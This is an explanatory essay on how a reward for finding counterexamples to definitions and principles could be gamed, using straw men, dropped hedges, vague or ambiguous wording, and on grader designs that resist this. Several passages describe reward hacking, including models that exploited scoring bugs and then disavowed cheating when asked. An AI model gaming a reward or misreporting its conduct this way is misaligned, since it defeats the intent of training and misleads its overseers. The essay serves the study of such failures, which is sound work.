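# How a reward for finding counterexamples to definitions and principles can be gamed, and which graders resist it

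## What a counterexample must show, and how finding one can be rewarded

A counterexample is a case that a definition or general principle classifies wrongly. Philosophers have used counterexamples to test definitions since antiquity. In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus defines justice as paying back debts, and Socrates responds by describing a friend who lends you a weapon while sane and asks for it back after going mad. You owe him the weapon, but returning it does not seem just.

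In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had one copy of a language model repeatedly attack a definition with a case while another copy rewrote the definition to handle it, for 20 concepts such as friend, game and lying. A developer could also train a model on this game by rewarding each successful counterexample. This is attractive because a single case looks much easier to check than a philosophical theory, but the model may learn easy ways to collect the reward without finding any real flaw. How serious this problem becomes depends on the grader, meaning the whole procedure that turns a proposed counterexample into a reward.

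No published experiment appears to have trained a model on a reward for philosophical counterexamples. The evidence comes from related work on models that look for counterexamples without being trained for the task, critic models that learn to persuade a judge, and test-writing models that learn to make code fail.

### How definitions fail

A definition (philosophers also call it an analysis) states the conditions that are necessary and sufficient for a concept to apply. A condition is necessary if nothing falls under the concept without meeting it, and sufficient if everything that meets it falls under the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example that if Nellie is an elephant, she has a trunk. Being an elephant is then sufficient for having a trunk, and having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant. A single condition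 can be both, as in the traditional definition of a Cockney as someone born within the sound of the Bow Bells, where everyone born there is a Cockney and nobody else is.

A definition has the form "*x* is a C if and only if *x* meets conditions K". It is too broad if something could meet K without being a C, and too narrow if something could be a C without meeting K. Philosophers usually intend a definition to hold in every possible situation, so an imaginary case refutes it just as a real one does.

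One starting definition in Drucker and Mahowald's experiment was "A game is an activity done for fun." A model answered with a stressed professional poker player who plays without enjoying it. Poker is still a game, so the definition is too narrow. All five human raters accepted the case, and so did Claude Opus 4.5, the language model the researchers used as an automatic judge.

The running example from here on fails in the other direction, by being too broad. Drucker and Mahowald use it to illustrate what an analysis is: "To lie is to say something when you don't believe it's true." An actor playing Macbeth who announces on stage that he has done the deed knows he has killed nobody. He fits the definition, but he has not lied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) agrees that acting in a play is not lying, and nor are jokes, irony and fiction,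 provided the speaker does not want the audience to believe the words. Marsili's *Lying and Insincerity* makes the general point that saying what you believe to be false is widely agreed to be necessary for lying, but is not sufficient.

A principle is a general claim about what is true or what people ought to do, and whoever holds it may or may not mean it to allow exceptions. The case of a friend who has gone mad and wants his weapon back refutes "Return what you have borrowed" if the principle is meant to hold on every occasion, but not if it is a rule of thumb, because its holder already expected exceptions like this one.

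### Why anyone would reward this

Training works best where a machine can check the answer. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) note in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that current methods depend heavily on abundant data and reliable feedback, and that models are typically worse at tasks nobody can verify by experiment or mathematics. Philosophy is the extreme case. Carlsmith points out in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that even in a field like futurism, one can grade short-range forecasts after the fact, but philosophy, and ethics in particular, never gets such empirical feedback.

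The proposed workaround is to grade arguments rather than conclusions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, illustrate this with utilitarianism. Nobody can look up whether it is the best moral theory. But suppose Alice defends it, and Bob objects that people's moral reactions to trolley-style cases seem to depend on more than consequences, and that utilitarians have trouble with infinite amounts of value. People on either side can agree that the trolley objection is more central, and that the infinity objection is nearly irrelevant if Alice restricted herself to finite situations. The researchers admit that this approach is hard to justify theoretically. They base it on the observation that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet opponents often agree about which arguments are important.

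A counterexample is a very short argument, consisting of one scenario and one verdict. It also seems to suit the hope that people can recognise good philosophical reasoning they could not have produced, a difference Carlsmith calls the gap between generation and evaluation. Many readers who would never have thought of the poker professional case see its point at once.

### The simplest reward loop

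Reinforcement learning is training by score. A model produces outputs, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely and outputs like the low-scoring ones less likely. Nobody has to show the model a correct answer. Applied to counterexamples, the most basic version runs like this:

1. A program picks a claim, say the definition of lying, and gives it to the refuter, which is the model in training.
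2. The refuter writes a case and explains briefly why the claim gets it wrong.
3. The program passes the claim and the case to a judge model, a second language model that gives verdicts, and asks whether the counterexample is valid.
4. A yes earns the refuter a reward of 1, and a no earns it 0.
5. The learning algorithm makes outputs like the ones that earned a 1 more likely, and the program moves on to the next claim.

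This loop has already been used, though on mathematics problems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it as the baseline for a more elaborate method. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A model wrote a solution, and a weaker judge model, which stayed fixed during training, voted on it eight times. The reward was the share of favourable votes, so six out of eight gave 0.75.

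The closest precedent in subject matter is *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), which trained a small language model to write moral arguments. The paper extracted 156 dilemmas from classic literature and used a logic solver to confirm that in each one a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. The model wrote eight competing arguments for each dilemma under each of five ethical frameworks, then compared them in pairs, and the arguments it preferred earned more reward. Training made the model more decisive. On highly ambiguous dilemmas in a separate benchmark, swapping the order of the two options changed its verdict in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% after. It also used "must" and "should" much more often. But its accuracy on a test of matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. That is a small drop in a small model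 that acted as its own judge, so it is weak evidence of how a strong independent judge would fare. Still, the results show that rewarding a model for arguments that a judge model prefers can change how it argues without improving its moral judgment.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is raising the measured reward without doing what the designers meant the reward to encourage. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, uses the term for models that exploit imperfections in a learned reward signal and so maximise a proxy without achieving the task's real goal. Kenton and colleagues could observe this because they had the correct answers to their mathematics problems and kept them out of training. In the baseline, the reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell.

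Some reward hacking looks like plain cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes AI systems that got impossibly high scores on test tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. The systems could recognise that users would not want this, and they disavowed cheating when the evaluators asked about it. But reward hacking can also happen without anything like a plan. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) retells an episode at OpenAI in which a reward model happened to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models in training learned to mention creatures, and the habit spread further when OpenAI used those outputs to train new models.

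The loop above rewards a case when the judge model outputs "yes," so reward hacking there means producing cases that get a yes without exposing a real flaw in the claim. If a verbal habit makes a yes slightly more likely, training will strengthen that habit, as it did with the goblins.

### Five conditions

The judge's question, "is this a valid counterexample?", combines several questions. Drucker and Mahowald had to split it. Their raters chose between four verdicts: the case shows the definition to be too broad, it shows it to be too narrow, the definition already handles the case correctly, or the case is unclear. They also scored the importance of each case from 1 to 5. Combining those categories with what philosophers have written about the method gives five conditions for a good counterexample, all of which the actor case meets: right target, judgeable case, fit with the definition's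 wording, contrary verdict on the concept, and importance.

A counterexample should target the claim that the defender (the person or system holding the definition or principle) actually put forward. The running definition of lying has only two parts, saying something and not believing it, and the actor meets both without lying. The traditional definition also requires an intention that the listener believe the statement. Using the actor against a defender who held that definition would mean attacking a cruder claim than the defender made, because the actor has no such intention.

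A judgeable case tells a reader enough to reach a verdict. This is harder than it sounds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logical Structure of the Method of Cases* explains with Edmund Gettier's 1963 counterexamples to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Gettier described people who have a justified true belief and yet seem not to know the thing they believe. Timothy Williamson objected that any such story leaves details open, and that one can fill them in so that the person does know or has no justification. Anna-Sara Malmgren answers that a refutation needs only one possible way of filling in the story. Even if she is right, a grader needs a description whose natural reading settles the matter. For example, philosophers have imagined an actor who delivers a line about his life being too short because he wants the audience to think he is really dying. He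 would count as lying under the traditional definition. So a case meant to show an actor saying something false without lying should specify an ordinary performance, a scripted line and no wish that anyone believe it.

A counterexample fits the definition's wording if the case meets or fails the stated conditions as claimed, on an ordinary reading of the words. The actor does not believe his line, so the only room for dispute is whether he "says" it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on lying counts an actor's line in a play as a statement. A defender can replace "say" with "assert", much as the philosopher Roy Sorensen does when he defines lying as "just asserting what one does not believe". But that is a repair, a change to the definition that removes the counterexample, and a defender who makes it concedes that the original wording failed.

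Next comes the contrary verdict. Competent speakers have to judge the case the opposite way from the definition, and they have to be judging the same concept. Pourghannad and Hosseini, in *The Counterexample Method and Armchair Philosophy*, put the second half sharply: if the critic's word "knowledge" picks out a different concept from the theorist's, the critic's verdict may be true and still refute nothing. With lying the risk is real, because, as Marsili notes, psychologists and biologists often use "lying" for deception in general. A critic with that usage could object that a man who dyes his hair lies without saying a word, and would be talking about something else. The actor raises no such problem, since in the everyday sense of the word playgoers do not call him a liar. (Agreement across the centuries is less perfect. Augustine and Aquinas thought an untruthful statement was enough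 for a lie, and Aquinas counted lies told in jest. No contemporary philosopher defends that view.)

Pourghannad and Hosseini also draw a much more radical conclusion, that counterexamples contribute nothing to refuting a definition. They argue that a critic who grasps the concept well enough to judge cases reliably could see that the definition is false just by comparing it with the concept. This argument assumes a very demanding standard for having a concept. By that standard, everyone who accepted the justified-true-belief theory until they read Gettier lacked the concept of knowledge, which is hard to believe. People are often better at sorting cases than at stating the rule they sort by, and the counterexample game depends on that difference.

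Importance, the condition least related to logic, depends partly on what a counterexample forces the defender to abandon. A case can, strictly speaking, refute a definition but leave intact everything its defender cares about. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, goes further and argues that even Gettier's cases may not justify giving up a simple, systematic and largely successful theory for a complicated one.

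The actor is a good counterexample here too, because he exposes a missing condition that philosophers have argued about ever since. Some say the condition is an intention to deceive. Thomas Carson objects with the example of a student who cheated but tells the dean he did not, because the dean punishes only students who confess. The student knows that the dean knows he cheated, so he seems to be lying without hoping to deceive anyone. Some philosophers reply that he does intend to deceive. Others accept the example and say the missing condition is genuine assertion, and they then have to explain how asserting something differs from merely saying it.

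A judge model that gives a single yes or no has to check all five conditions at once, and a refuter can learn to exploit this in training. Each easy tactic makes one condition appear to be met while the judge attends to the others, which the case may actually meet. The refuter can attack a claim the defender never made, so that the case seems to have the right target. It can stretch a word or use a vague one, so that the case seems to fit the wording or to support the contrary verdict. It can also present an incoherent scenario as a case that can be judged, or a real exception that no defender minds as an important one.

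## Attacking a claim the defender did not make

Suppose the refuter receives the running definition, "To lie is to say something when you don't believe it's true," and answers with the case of a woman who tells a tourist that the next train leaves at 9:15. The timetable changed that morning. Her statement was false, but she believed it, and nobody would call her a liar. The refuter concludes that the definition fails.

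The refuter is right that the woman did not lie, but her case does not refute the definition, which depends on what the speaker believes. She believed her own words, so she did not lie by that definition either. Her case refutes a different definition, "to lie is to say something false." Drucker and Mahowald would classify it as a case that the original definition already handles. A judge model could still miss the substitution because the case otherwise looks fine. The scenario is easy to judge, the verdict is obvious, and the difference between lying and being mistaken matters to any account of lying.

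Argumentation theorists call this a straw man. Walton's *The straw man fallacy* takes a three-part description from a logic textbook by Johnson and Blair: a critic attributes a position to someone, that person holds a different position, and the critic attacks the attributed position as though the person held it. A critic can do this without noticing the mismatch, and so can a refuter if attacks on an easier claim happened to earn more reward during training.

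### Distorting, selecting and inventing

The woman at the station is an example of distortion, the textbook kind of straw man. *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006) argues that a critic can also mislead without distorting anyone's view. The critic can pick a relatively weak opponent and so misrepresent how strong the opposition is, as *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (Ribeiro, 2008) explains. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (Aikin and Casey, 2014) calls a version of this the weak man, and adds the hollow man, an opponent the critic has made up.

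Their example of a weak man is a critic of the local food movement who refutes its claim to save fuel and then dismisses the whole movement, ignoring its arguments about fertiliser and local farms. Similarly, a refuter asked to attack the general view that liars say what they do not believe could quote the running definition word for word, use the actor playing Macbeth as a counterexample, and reject the whole approach. The quotation is accurate and the actor does refute the running definition, but not the traditional one, which also requires an intention to deceive.

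A refuter building a hollow man might write, "Some people say that a lie is any statement that hurts the listener," and then describe a doctor whose honest diagnosis hurts a patient. Aikin and Casey treat "some say" as a warning sign because it hides who holds the view. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studies how research papers on language technology contrast their choices with rejected alternatives. Its test also works here: an alternative is a straw man if no competent author in the field would seriously adopt or defend it.

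How easily a refuter can use each tactic depends on the text the program gives it. With a one-sentence definition, distortion is the main danger, because there is little to select from and an invented opponent looks out of place. Selecting and inventing are much easier with longer texts that contain several claims and arguments, such as the passages from books and blogs in the dataset of Cooper and colleagues.

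Aikin and Casey do not think these moves are always wrong. A critic may refute a silly argument first to clear it out of the way. The move becomes a fallacy when the critic uses it to end the discussion too early or to make the opponent look incompetent. In the simple reward loop, a yes always ends the discussion, because nobody replies and the program moves on to the next claim.

### Small changes of wording

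A refuter can often misstate a claim by changing one word. Walton connects the straw man with a much older fallacy, *secundum quid*, in which someone drops the qualifications from a generalisation or treats a rule with exceptions as absolute. If the defender says that people usually feel uneasy when they lie, the refuter changes "usually" to "always" and offers as a counterexample a con man who feels no unease. Similarly, the refuter can change "a lie may end a friendship" to "a lie must end a friendship" and cite a friendship that survived a lie.

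Refuters also commonly treat an illustration as a definition. A defender explains lying with the example of a boy who falsely tells his mother he has done his homework. The refuter takes this to mean that lies are things children tell their parents, and offers a lie between two business partners as a counterexample. Walton quotes Stuart Chase's early description of this trick, in which the critic takes "a few stray characteristics" and builds a dummy around them.

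Walton and Macagno (2019), in *Diagnosing Misattribution of Commitments*, discuss a case where the critic replaces the defender's conclusion with a different one. A citizen proposes a ban on television advertisements for beer and wine because they encourage teenagers to drink. An industry representative replies that you cannot get people to give up drinking, which the citizen never proposed. Walton and Macagno point out that the reply still has some force, because if nobody can be made to give up drinking, teenagers can't be either. Many straw men are partly relevant in this way, which makes them hard to dismiss at a glance.

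*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) summarises research suggesting that a straw man is more persuasive when its wording stays close to the original than when it is a loose paraphrase, and when its audience has little motivation to think critically about the argument.

Language models drop qualifications even when nobody rewards them for it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. For medical articles, the odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models as for expert human writers. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse overall, although the Claude models tested did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Newer systems do something similar. Singha Roy, Wadhwa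 and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, rated how far the conclusions in AI-written research reports went beyond their cited sources. For all seven systems, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT 5.6, at least a fifth of the conclusions were materially too strong or too broad. The share was 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research.

Neither study involved attacking a claim, but they suggest that a refuter will produce some straw men by accident from the start, and that the reward will then reinforce the ones the judge misses.

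### "Potentially dangerous"

In an example from the rubric Cooper and colleagues wrote for their raters, the position is that AI can remember everything and that this ability makes AI agents "potentially very dangerous." The critique is that remembering everything does not necessarily make an agent dangerous, and it describes an agent that remembers a lot and is fairly harmless.

The position is only that such agents are dangerous with some low probability, or in the right circumstances, which is compatible with a harmless agent. The critique refutes the claim that such agents are dangerous with high probability or in all circumstances, and the defender loses almost nothing by giving that claim up. Centrality measures how much the position would be weakened if the claim under attack were false, so the rubric gives the critique very low centrality, even if its refutation of that claim is complete.

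One harmless agent refutes "every agent with perfect memory is dangerous," but no number of harmless agents refutes "some agents with perfect memory could be dangerous." Refuting the second claim takes a general argument, for example that memory can never add to what an agent can do. A refuter rewarded only for cases therefore cannot honestly score against a claim about what is possible, and the easiest dishonest way is to misstate it as a claim about what must be true.

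A critic can also attribute to the defender a conclusion they did not draw. In another example from the rubric, a text says only that the single transferable vote resists tactical voting better than first-past-the-post. The objection that it elects more extreme candidates does not refute this claim, because the text never said that the single transferable vote was better overall. This mistake is easy to make because many people who make the narrower claim also believe the broader one.

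### Claims that allow exceptions

A single exception is enough to refute a definition, but not always a principle. For example, a woman hiding a refugee might tell the soldiers at her door that she is alone in the house. Most people think she would be doing nothing wrong. Whether her case refutes a principle about lying depends on how strong the principle is.

| The principle | Does her case refute it? | What would refute it |
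|---|---|---|
| Every lie is wrong. | Yes | Her case, or any other innocent lie |
| Lies are usually wrong. | No | Evidence that at least half of all lies are innocent |
| Other things being equal, lying is wrong. | No, because a life is at stake | A lie that is not wrong although nothing speaks in its favour |
| A lie can be wrong. | No | An argument that no lie is ever wrong |
| Lying is wrong. | It depends on what the defender means | It depends on what the defender means |

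"Other things being equal" marks a principle about one consideration that others can outweigh, so a refuter has to test it with a case where nothing outweighs that consideration. A card game in which all the players have agreed to bluff might work. When a player falsely says that she holds two aces, no life is at stake and no duty conflicts with telling the truth, yet she seems to do nothing even slightly wrong. If her bluff is a lie, it seems to be a counterexample to the principle that lying is wrong, other things being equal.

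"Lying is wrong" is a generic, a statement about a category without a word like "all" or "most" to specify how much of it the speaker means. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) give the example "people benefit from a Mediterranean diet" in *Generics in science communication*, where "people" can refer to some, many or all people. Often only the context shows which is meant. Walton and Macagno discuss a speaker who reports that a motion won a majority but failed because too few members were present, and a critic who complains that majority rule no longer applies in parliament, although everyone involved knows that majority rule has exceptions like this one.

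An exception can still damage a generic if it represents the normal case. If the refuter showed that most everyday lies are small courtesies that nobody minds, "lying is wrong" would look doubtful even as a loose generalisation. The refugee example does not have this effect, because her situation is extraordinary.

Models may read generics too strictly. Peters and colleagues asked 432 people, along with ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to rate on a five-point scale how broadly various research findings applied. For findings in generic form, psychologists gave ratings 0.32 points lower than laypeople, and biomedical researchers 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points higher than the laypeople's, and DeepSeek's 0.53 points higher. Peters and colleagues did not test philosophical principles or ask whether an exception would refute a finding. But a judge model with the same tendency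 would read "lying is wrong" as closer to "every lie is wrong" than a careful defender intended, and would reward exceptions the defender had expected.

### Hiding behind hedges

Defenders can abuse qualifiers too. If a defender can dismiss every exception by pointing to "usually" or "other things being equal," the principle may not claim anything. Some participants in the study by Peters and colleagues made this complaint about research findings that used "might." One wrote that such a sentence "is guarded to a point where it avoids stating anything at all."

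Aikin and Casey describe a related trick, the iron man, where someone replaces a bad claim with a better one. The Republican congressman Eric Cantor denied in a television interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes, and the interviewer correctly said that he had. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that taxes were lower overall after Reagan's presidency, a different claim that made the interviewer's fair criticism look like an attack on a straw man. The same thing would happen if the defender of the running definition answered the actor counterexample by saying that the definition was obviously only about sincere conversation. The original wording doesn't include that limit.

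Ignoring hedges would not solve the problem, because they are often part of what a claim says. *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026) notes that words like "may" and "suggests" can define a claim. Walton offers a more promising rule, that the speaker's exact words, quoted in context, are the ultimate evidence of the speaker's position. This rule stops the refuter from deleting a "usually" and the defender from adding one after the attack.

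The remaining hedges were there from the beginning but are empty. One way to find them is to ask the defender, before any attack, to describe a case that would count against the principle. A defender who would give up "other things being equal, lying is wrong" because of the card game has made a real claim. The hedge is empty if the defender instead replies that the players' consent is another thing that was not equal, and would say something similar about any innocent lie.

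### Why the judge pays

*Fooling the Victim* (2021) agrees with Aikin and Casey that a straw man typically fools someone other than the person it misrepresents, and quotes Casey's remark that the trick works especially well when the victim is not around to respond. In the reward loop, the defender is absent and the judge model is the audience. If the judge sees only the refuter's text, with the claim restated in the refuter's words, it cannot tell that the claim was changed.

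A judge that sees the original claim can detect a straw man, but only if it compares the two wordings. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models resist fallacious arguments. Models that answered a factual question correctly and resisted a bare false claim then faced up to three fallacious arguments for that claim. Llama-3.1-405B avoided switching to the wrong answer 57% of the time when the arguments were straw men, compared with 88% for slippery-slope arguments. DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, resisted straw men 86% of the time on one set of questions. These models are old by now and the questions had factual answers, so the results are weak evidence of how a current judge would handle philosophy, but they show that straw men can work on models as well as on people.

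A judge model told to look for straw men might find them even in honest counterexamples. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed a short business argument and praised its author for rejecting a false choice. When the model had a saved note from a student who had asked for strict grading, it called the same move a straw man. It asserted a flaw in all ten trials with such notes and in none of the ten without them.

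Sometimes the designers create the straw man themselves, by giving the refuter a claim so badly worded that nobody would defend it. The refuter can then attack the literal wording and collect the reward without finding anything of interest. Drucker and Mahowald deliberately started from simple definitions, such as "A person you like who also likes you" for "friend". When Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself and also acted as judge, it accepted 69% of the first counterexamples, but only 42–50% of those in the next two rounds, after some repairs to the definitions.

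### Where expert raters disagreed

Even careful human readers often disagree about what a text claims. Drucker and Mahowald's raters split over a definition that said accusing someone means saying that they did something wrong. The proposed counterexample was a mother who tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three of the five raters accepted the counterexample. One thought the remark was an accusation and the definition covered it. The fifth found the definition ambiguous because it could require the speaker either to say that the deed was wrong or only to mention a deed that is in fact wrong.

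Cooper and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. Four of their raters scored the same 52 critiques, and two others scored some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing the results. The most common causes of large disagreements included different interpretations of the position or the critique, and different views about how much detail a critique needs. The researchers say interpretation was perhaps the biggest source of hard-to-resolve disagreements across the whole dataset, and that interpreting the critiques caused more trouble than interpreting the positions. Even though one position was a blog post by Oesterheld, a member of the team, there was still debate about its main conclusion.

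Discussion brought nearly all the raters' scores to within 0.3 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters still found each other's readings implausible. In another, they differed over how compelling an appeal to intuition was. In the third, they disagreed about whether an objection was already "priced in," meaning that it is compatible with the position and obvious to anyone who would hold it.

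Under that position, the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The critique's objection was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it restricts choice, so the objection might tell them nothing new. But the position includes no argument for putting equality ahead of choice. The four raters' overall scores for the critique ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

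A single word can decide whether a claim already allows for an objection. If someone recommends a policy because of one advantage, replying that policies can have downsides is worthless, since everyone knows that. If they say we should adopt a policy *whenever* it has that advantage, the same reply counts against the claim, because the principle makes no allowance for downsides.

The raters also struggled with vague critiques that came close to a good objection without making it. They disagreed about how much credit to give, particularly when a model made a correct point and then showed in its next sentences that it did not understand it. Cooper and colleagues suggest using positions that take more explaining to refute, because readers can easily read a simple objection into a vague critique but are less likely to do so with a sophisticated one.

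## Exploiting vague wording

A refuter can quote the defender's claim word for word and still cheat by choosing a case that the wording does not settle, because the claim is vague, ambiguous, or missing a detail.

A word is vague if it has borderline cases, in which competent speakers find it unsettled whether the word applies. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, gives the example of baldness. Some men are clearly bald and some clearly are not, but for others there is no answer, because nobody has fixed an exact number of hairs. A word is ambiguous if it has several senses, as "bank" does. A description lacks detail if it omits something the reader needs to know. More information can supply missing detail but cannot remove vagueness. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness, someone cuts one head off a two-headed man. No further fact about the man or the cut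 would settle whether he has been decapitated.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity, in which one vague word has many meanings, each more precise. Distinguishing vagueness from ordinary ambiguity still helps a grader, because a defender can usually say which sense of "bank" they meant, but not how many hairs they meant by "bald."

### A cheap case of each kind

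Suppose a man selling a used car tells the buyer, "The engine is fine," when he thinks there is about a 60% chance that it is. A refuter attacking the running definition, "To lie is to say something when you don't believe it's true," could argue that the definition is too broad because the man doesn't really believe his words but isn't lying, since he thinks they are probably true. The refuter could also argue that it is too narrow because he more or less believes them but is still lying by presenting a hunch as a fact. The story supports opposite objections because "believe" and "lie" are both vague in this case. The Open Encyclopedia reports that people asked whether an elevator is a vehicle disagree with one another and contradict their own answers. Whether a judge model accepts such a counterexample may depend only on how the refuter tells the story.

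Drucker and Mahowald report a counterexample that exploits a vague definition. The definition of "neighbor" required close proximity without specifying what counts as close, and the counterexample was a rural family whose nearest neighbor lives two miles away. It applies city standards to "close" and rural standards to "neighbor". The human raters and Claude Opus 4.5 all rejected it because two miles can be close in the countryside. The same family would refute a definition that set a limit of half a mile.

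The counterexample of the mother who says "You left the milk out again" relies on an ambiguity that one rater noticed in the definition of accusing. The definition could mean that an accuser has to say the deed was wrong. The mother doesn't say this, so if her remark is an accusation, the definition is too narrow. But if an accuser only has to mention a deed that is in fact wrong, the definition covers her remark and the counterexample fails.

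The more permissive reading also has a counterexample. A man might tell a friend admiringly, "You fiddled your expenses for years and nobody noticed." He mentions a real wrong without accusing anyone. So the definition fails on both readings, but each needs a different case, and a refuter that submits only the milk case has not refuted it.

### Switching senses

Ambiguity does more damage when a refuter uses a word in one sense to show that a case meets the definition and in another sense when giving the verdict. A lottery winner phones her sister and shouts, "I've won! I don't believe it!" She says she has won, by her own account doesn't believe it, and is obviously not lying, so the running definition seems to fail. But in the definition, believing something means taking it to be true, and she does think she has won. "I don't believe it" only expresses amazement. A grader can catch this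 by replacing the suspicious word with a paraphrase and checking whether the argument still works.

The switch can also affect the verdict. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers describes two people arguing about whether Sue lied when she made a false statement that she did not believe to be false. One says she did not, and the other says she did, because he wrongly thinks "lie" means any false statement. They agree about what Sue said, what she believed and how to judge her morally. Chalmers calls such a dispute verbal because it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means.

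His test for such disputes, the method of elimination, has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without that word on which the two sides still disagree in substance, and which would settle the original dispute if they agreed on it.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about something real. If there is none, it is probably verbal.

The method works well on the card player who falsely says she holds two aces. A refuter offers her bluff as a counterexample to "other things being equal, lying is wrong," and the defender replies that a bluff is not a lie. With the word "lie" banned, they may find they agree on everything: she said something false, the other players had consented to bluffing, and she did nothing wrong. In that case the defender gives up at most a choice of words. If the defender thinks the bluff was slightly wrong, they disagree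 about more than the word "lie."

Chalmers calls his variant for "What is X?" questions the subscript gambit. The two sides replace the disputed word with labels for their rival definitions. "Lie-1" could mean saying what you don't believe, and "lie-2" doing so with the intention to deceive. They can then argue about any disagreement that remains, such as whether every lie-1 is a breach of trust.

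The method has limits. Chalmers points out that banning a word can leave people unable to express a real disagreement, as it would in a language whose only moral word was "good." He also notes that words sometimes matter in themselves, as in contracts and laws.

Verbal disputes matter in the counterexample game too. Someone who insisted that the actor playing Macbeth is lying could agree with everyone else about what the actor believes, what the audience thinks and whether he deserves blame. Their dispute would be verbal by Chalmers's method. Yet the actor is a good counterexample, because the running definition is supposed to capture what people mean by "lie." A grader should therefore check how competent speakers use the word instead of rejecting every verbal dispute about a definition. These speakers agree with the refuter that the actor is not lying, and they agree that Sue did not lie.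 A purely verbal objection to a principle such as "lying is wrong" is usually worthless.

### A test for vague words

Supervaluation, a philosophical theory of vagueness, gives a more exact test. Suppose someone had to choose a precise limit for "bald." They could choose 5,000 hairs, 20,000 or something in between without misusing the word. Each choice is called a sharpening. A limit of a million hairs is an inadmissible sharpening because it would make every man bald. "A man with no hair is bald" is true on every admissible sharpening, so it is simply true, even though "bald" is vague. "A man with 12,000 hairs is bald" is true on some admissible sharpenings and false on others, so it is unsettled.

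By this test, a case refutes a definition only if the definition and the concept classify it differently on every admissible sharpening. Each sharpening must make precise both the words in the definition and the word it defines.

The car seller example fails this test. Suppose "believe" means thinking something more likely than not, and "lie" covers only statements that the speaker thinks are probably false. The seller believes what he says, so he isn't lying by the definition, and he isn't lying in this sharpened sense of "lie" either. One sharpening on which the definition and the concept agree is enough to disqualify the example.

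The definition of a friend as "a person you like who also likes you" has a counterexample that passes. Two commuters have taken the same train for years without exchanging a word, and each secretly adores the other. They like each other by any standard, however demanding. No reasonable sharpening of "friend" covers two people who have never communicated, so the definition is too broad however its terms are reasonably sharpened.

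The hard part is deciding which precise readings of vague wording are admissible. Rovai and Rovai (2026), in *One Scale, Four Texts*, did this for four published texts that grade diabetic retinopathy, the damage diabetes does to blood vessels in the eye. They admitted a reading only if the wording supported it, linked each reading to the words that allowed it, and excluded readings that needed medical knowledge from outside the text. They then checked cases such as an eye whose only abnormality is a fatty deposit away from the centre of vision. The English text reserves its lowest grade for eyes with no features of the disease, and a deposit is such a feature. The next grade up allows a deposit only alongside other features, and the higher grades need damage that this eye does not have. The eye has no retinopathy grade on any of the 12 admissible readings they found of the English text.

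Rovai and Rovai note that nobody can prove such a list of readings complete. A flaw that appears on every listed reading would disappear if someone found an admissible reading that avoids it. It is useful to make the defender name that reading. But if a defender could count "assert" as a reading of "say," the actor would no longer be a counterexample to the running definition. So the grader should decide from the wording which readings to admit, preferably before seeing any counterexample.

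The test can also be too strict. The definition of accusing fails on both of its readings, but no single case refutes it on both. The same problem arises if a tall man is defined as one who is at least 180 centimetres tall. Almost any other admissible limit for "tall" would produce a man whom the definition gets wrong, but a different man each time. Letting a refuter submit one case for each reading would solve the problem for "accuse." For "tall," the right objection is a general one, that the definition is more precise than the word.

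David Lewis argued that a vague definition can be right if its vagueness matches that of the concept. His example was the counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if things had been different. Roughly, Lewis held that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in those possible situations where A happens that are otherwise most like the actual one. "Most like" is vague, but so are counterfactuals. For example, if Julius Caesar had commanded the troops in Korea, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? Lewis thought either answer could be right in a suitable context, though not both at once. Deciding which similarities matter settles the answer. So showing that a definition has borderline cases does not count against it if the concept has the same ones.

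Timothy Williamson thinks that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know, so even borderline cases have an answer. The blog post *Biting Bullets* illustrates this with a single hair, perhaps number 32,207, that separates the bald from everyone else. If Williamson is right, the car seller either lied or did not, and the seller's case may refute the definition. But no judge could know that it does, so a grader would still have no good reason to reward it.

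### Small changes

Williamson has also described a heuristic, or quick rule of thumb, that makes people misjudge vague cases. *Heuristics* (Williamson 2023) gives the example of a man in London who wolf-whistles at Mary, who takes a step towards him and slaps him. Asked where she was when she slapped him, people answer "London," though the story doesn't say so and a person can leave London by taking a step. Williamson attributes this answer to the persistence heuristic, the rule that small changes don't matter. The rule works often enough to be useful, and people can't do without it because they can't constantly recheck everything they know.

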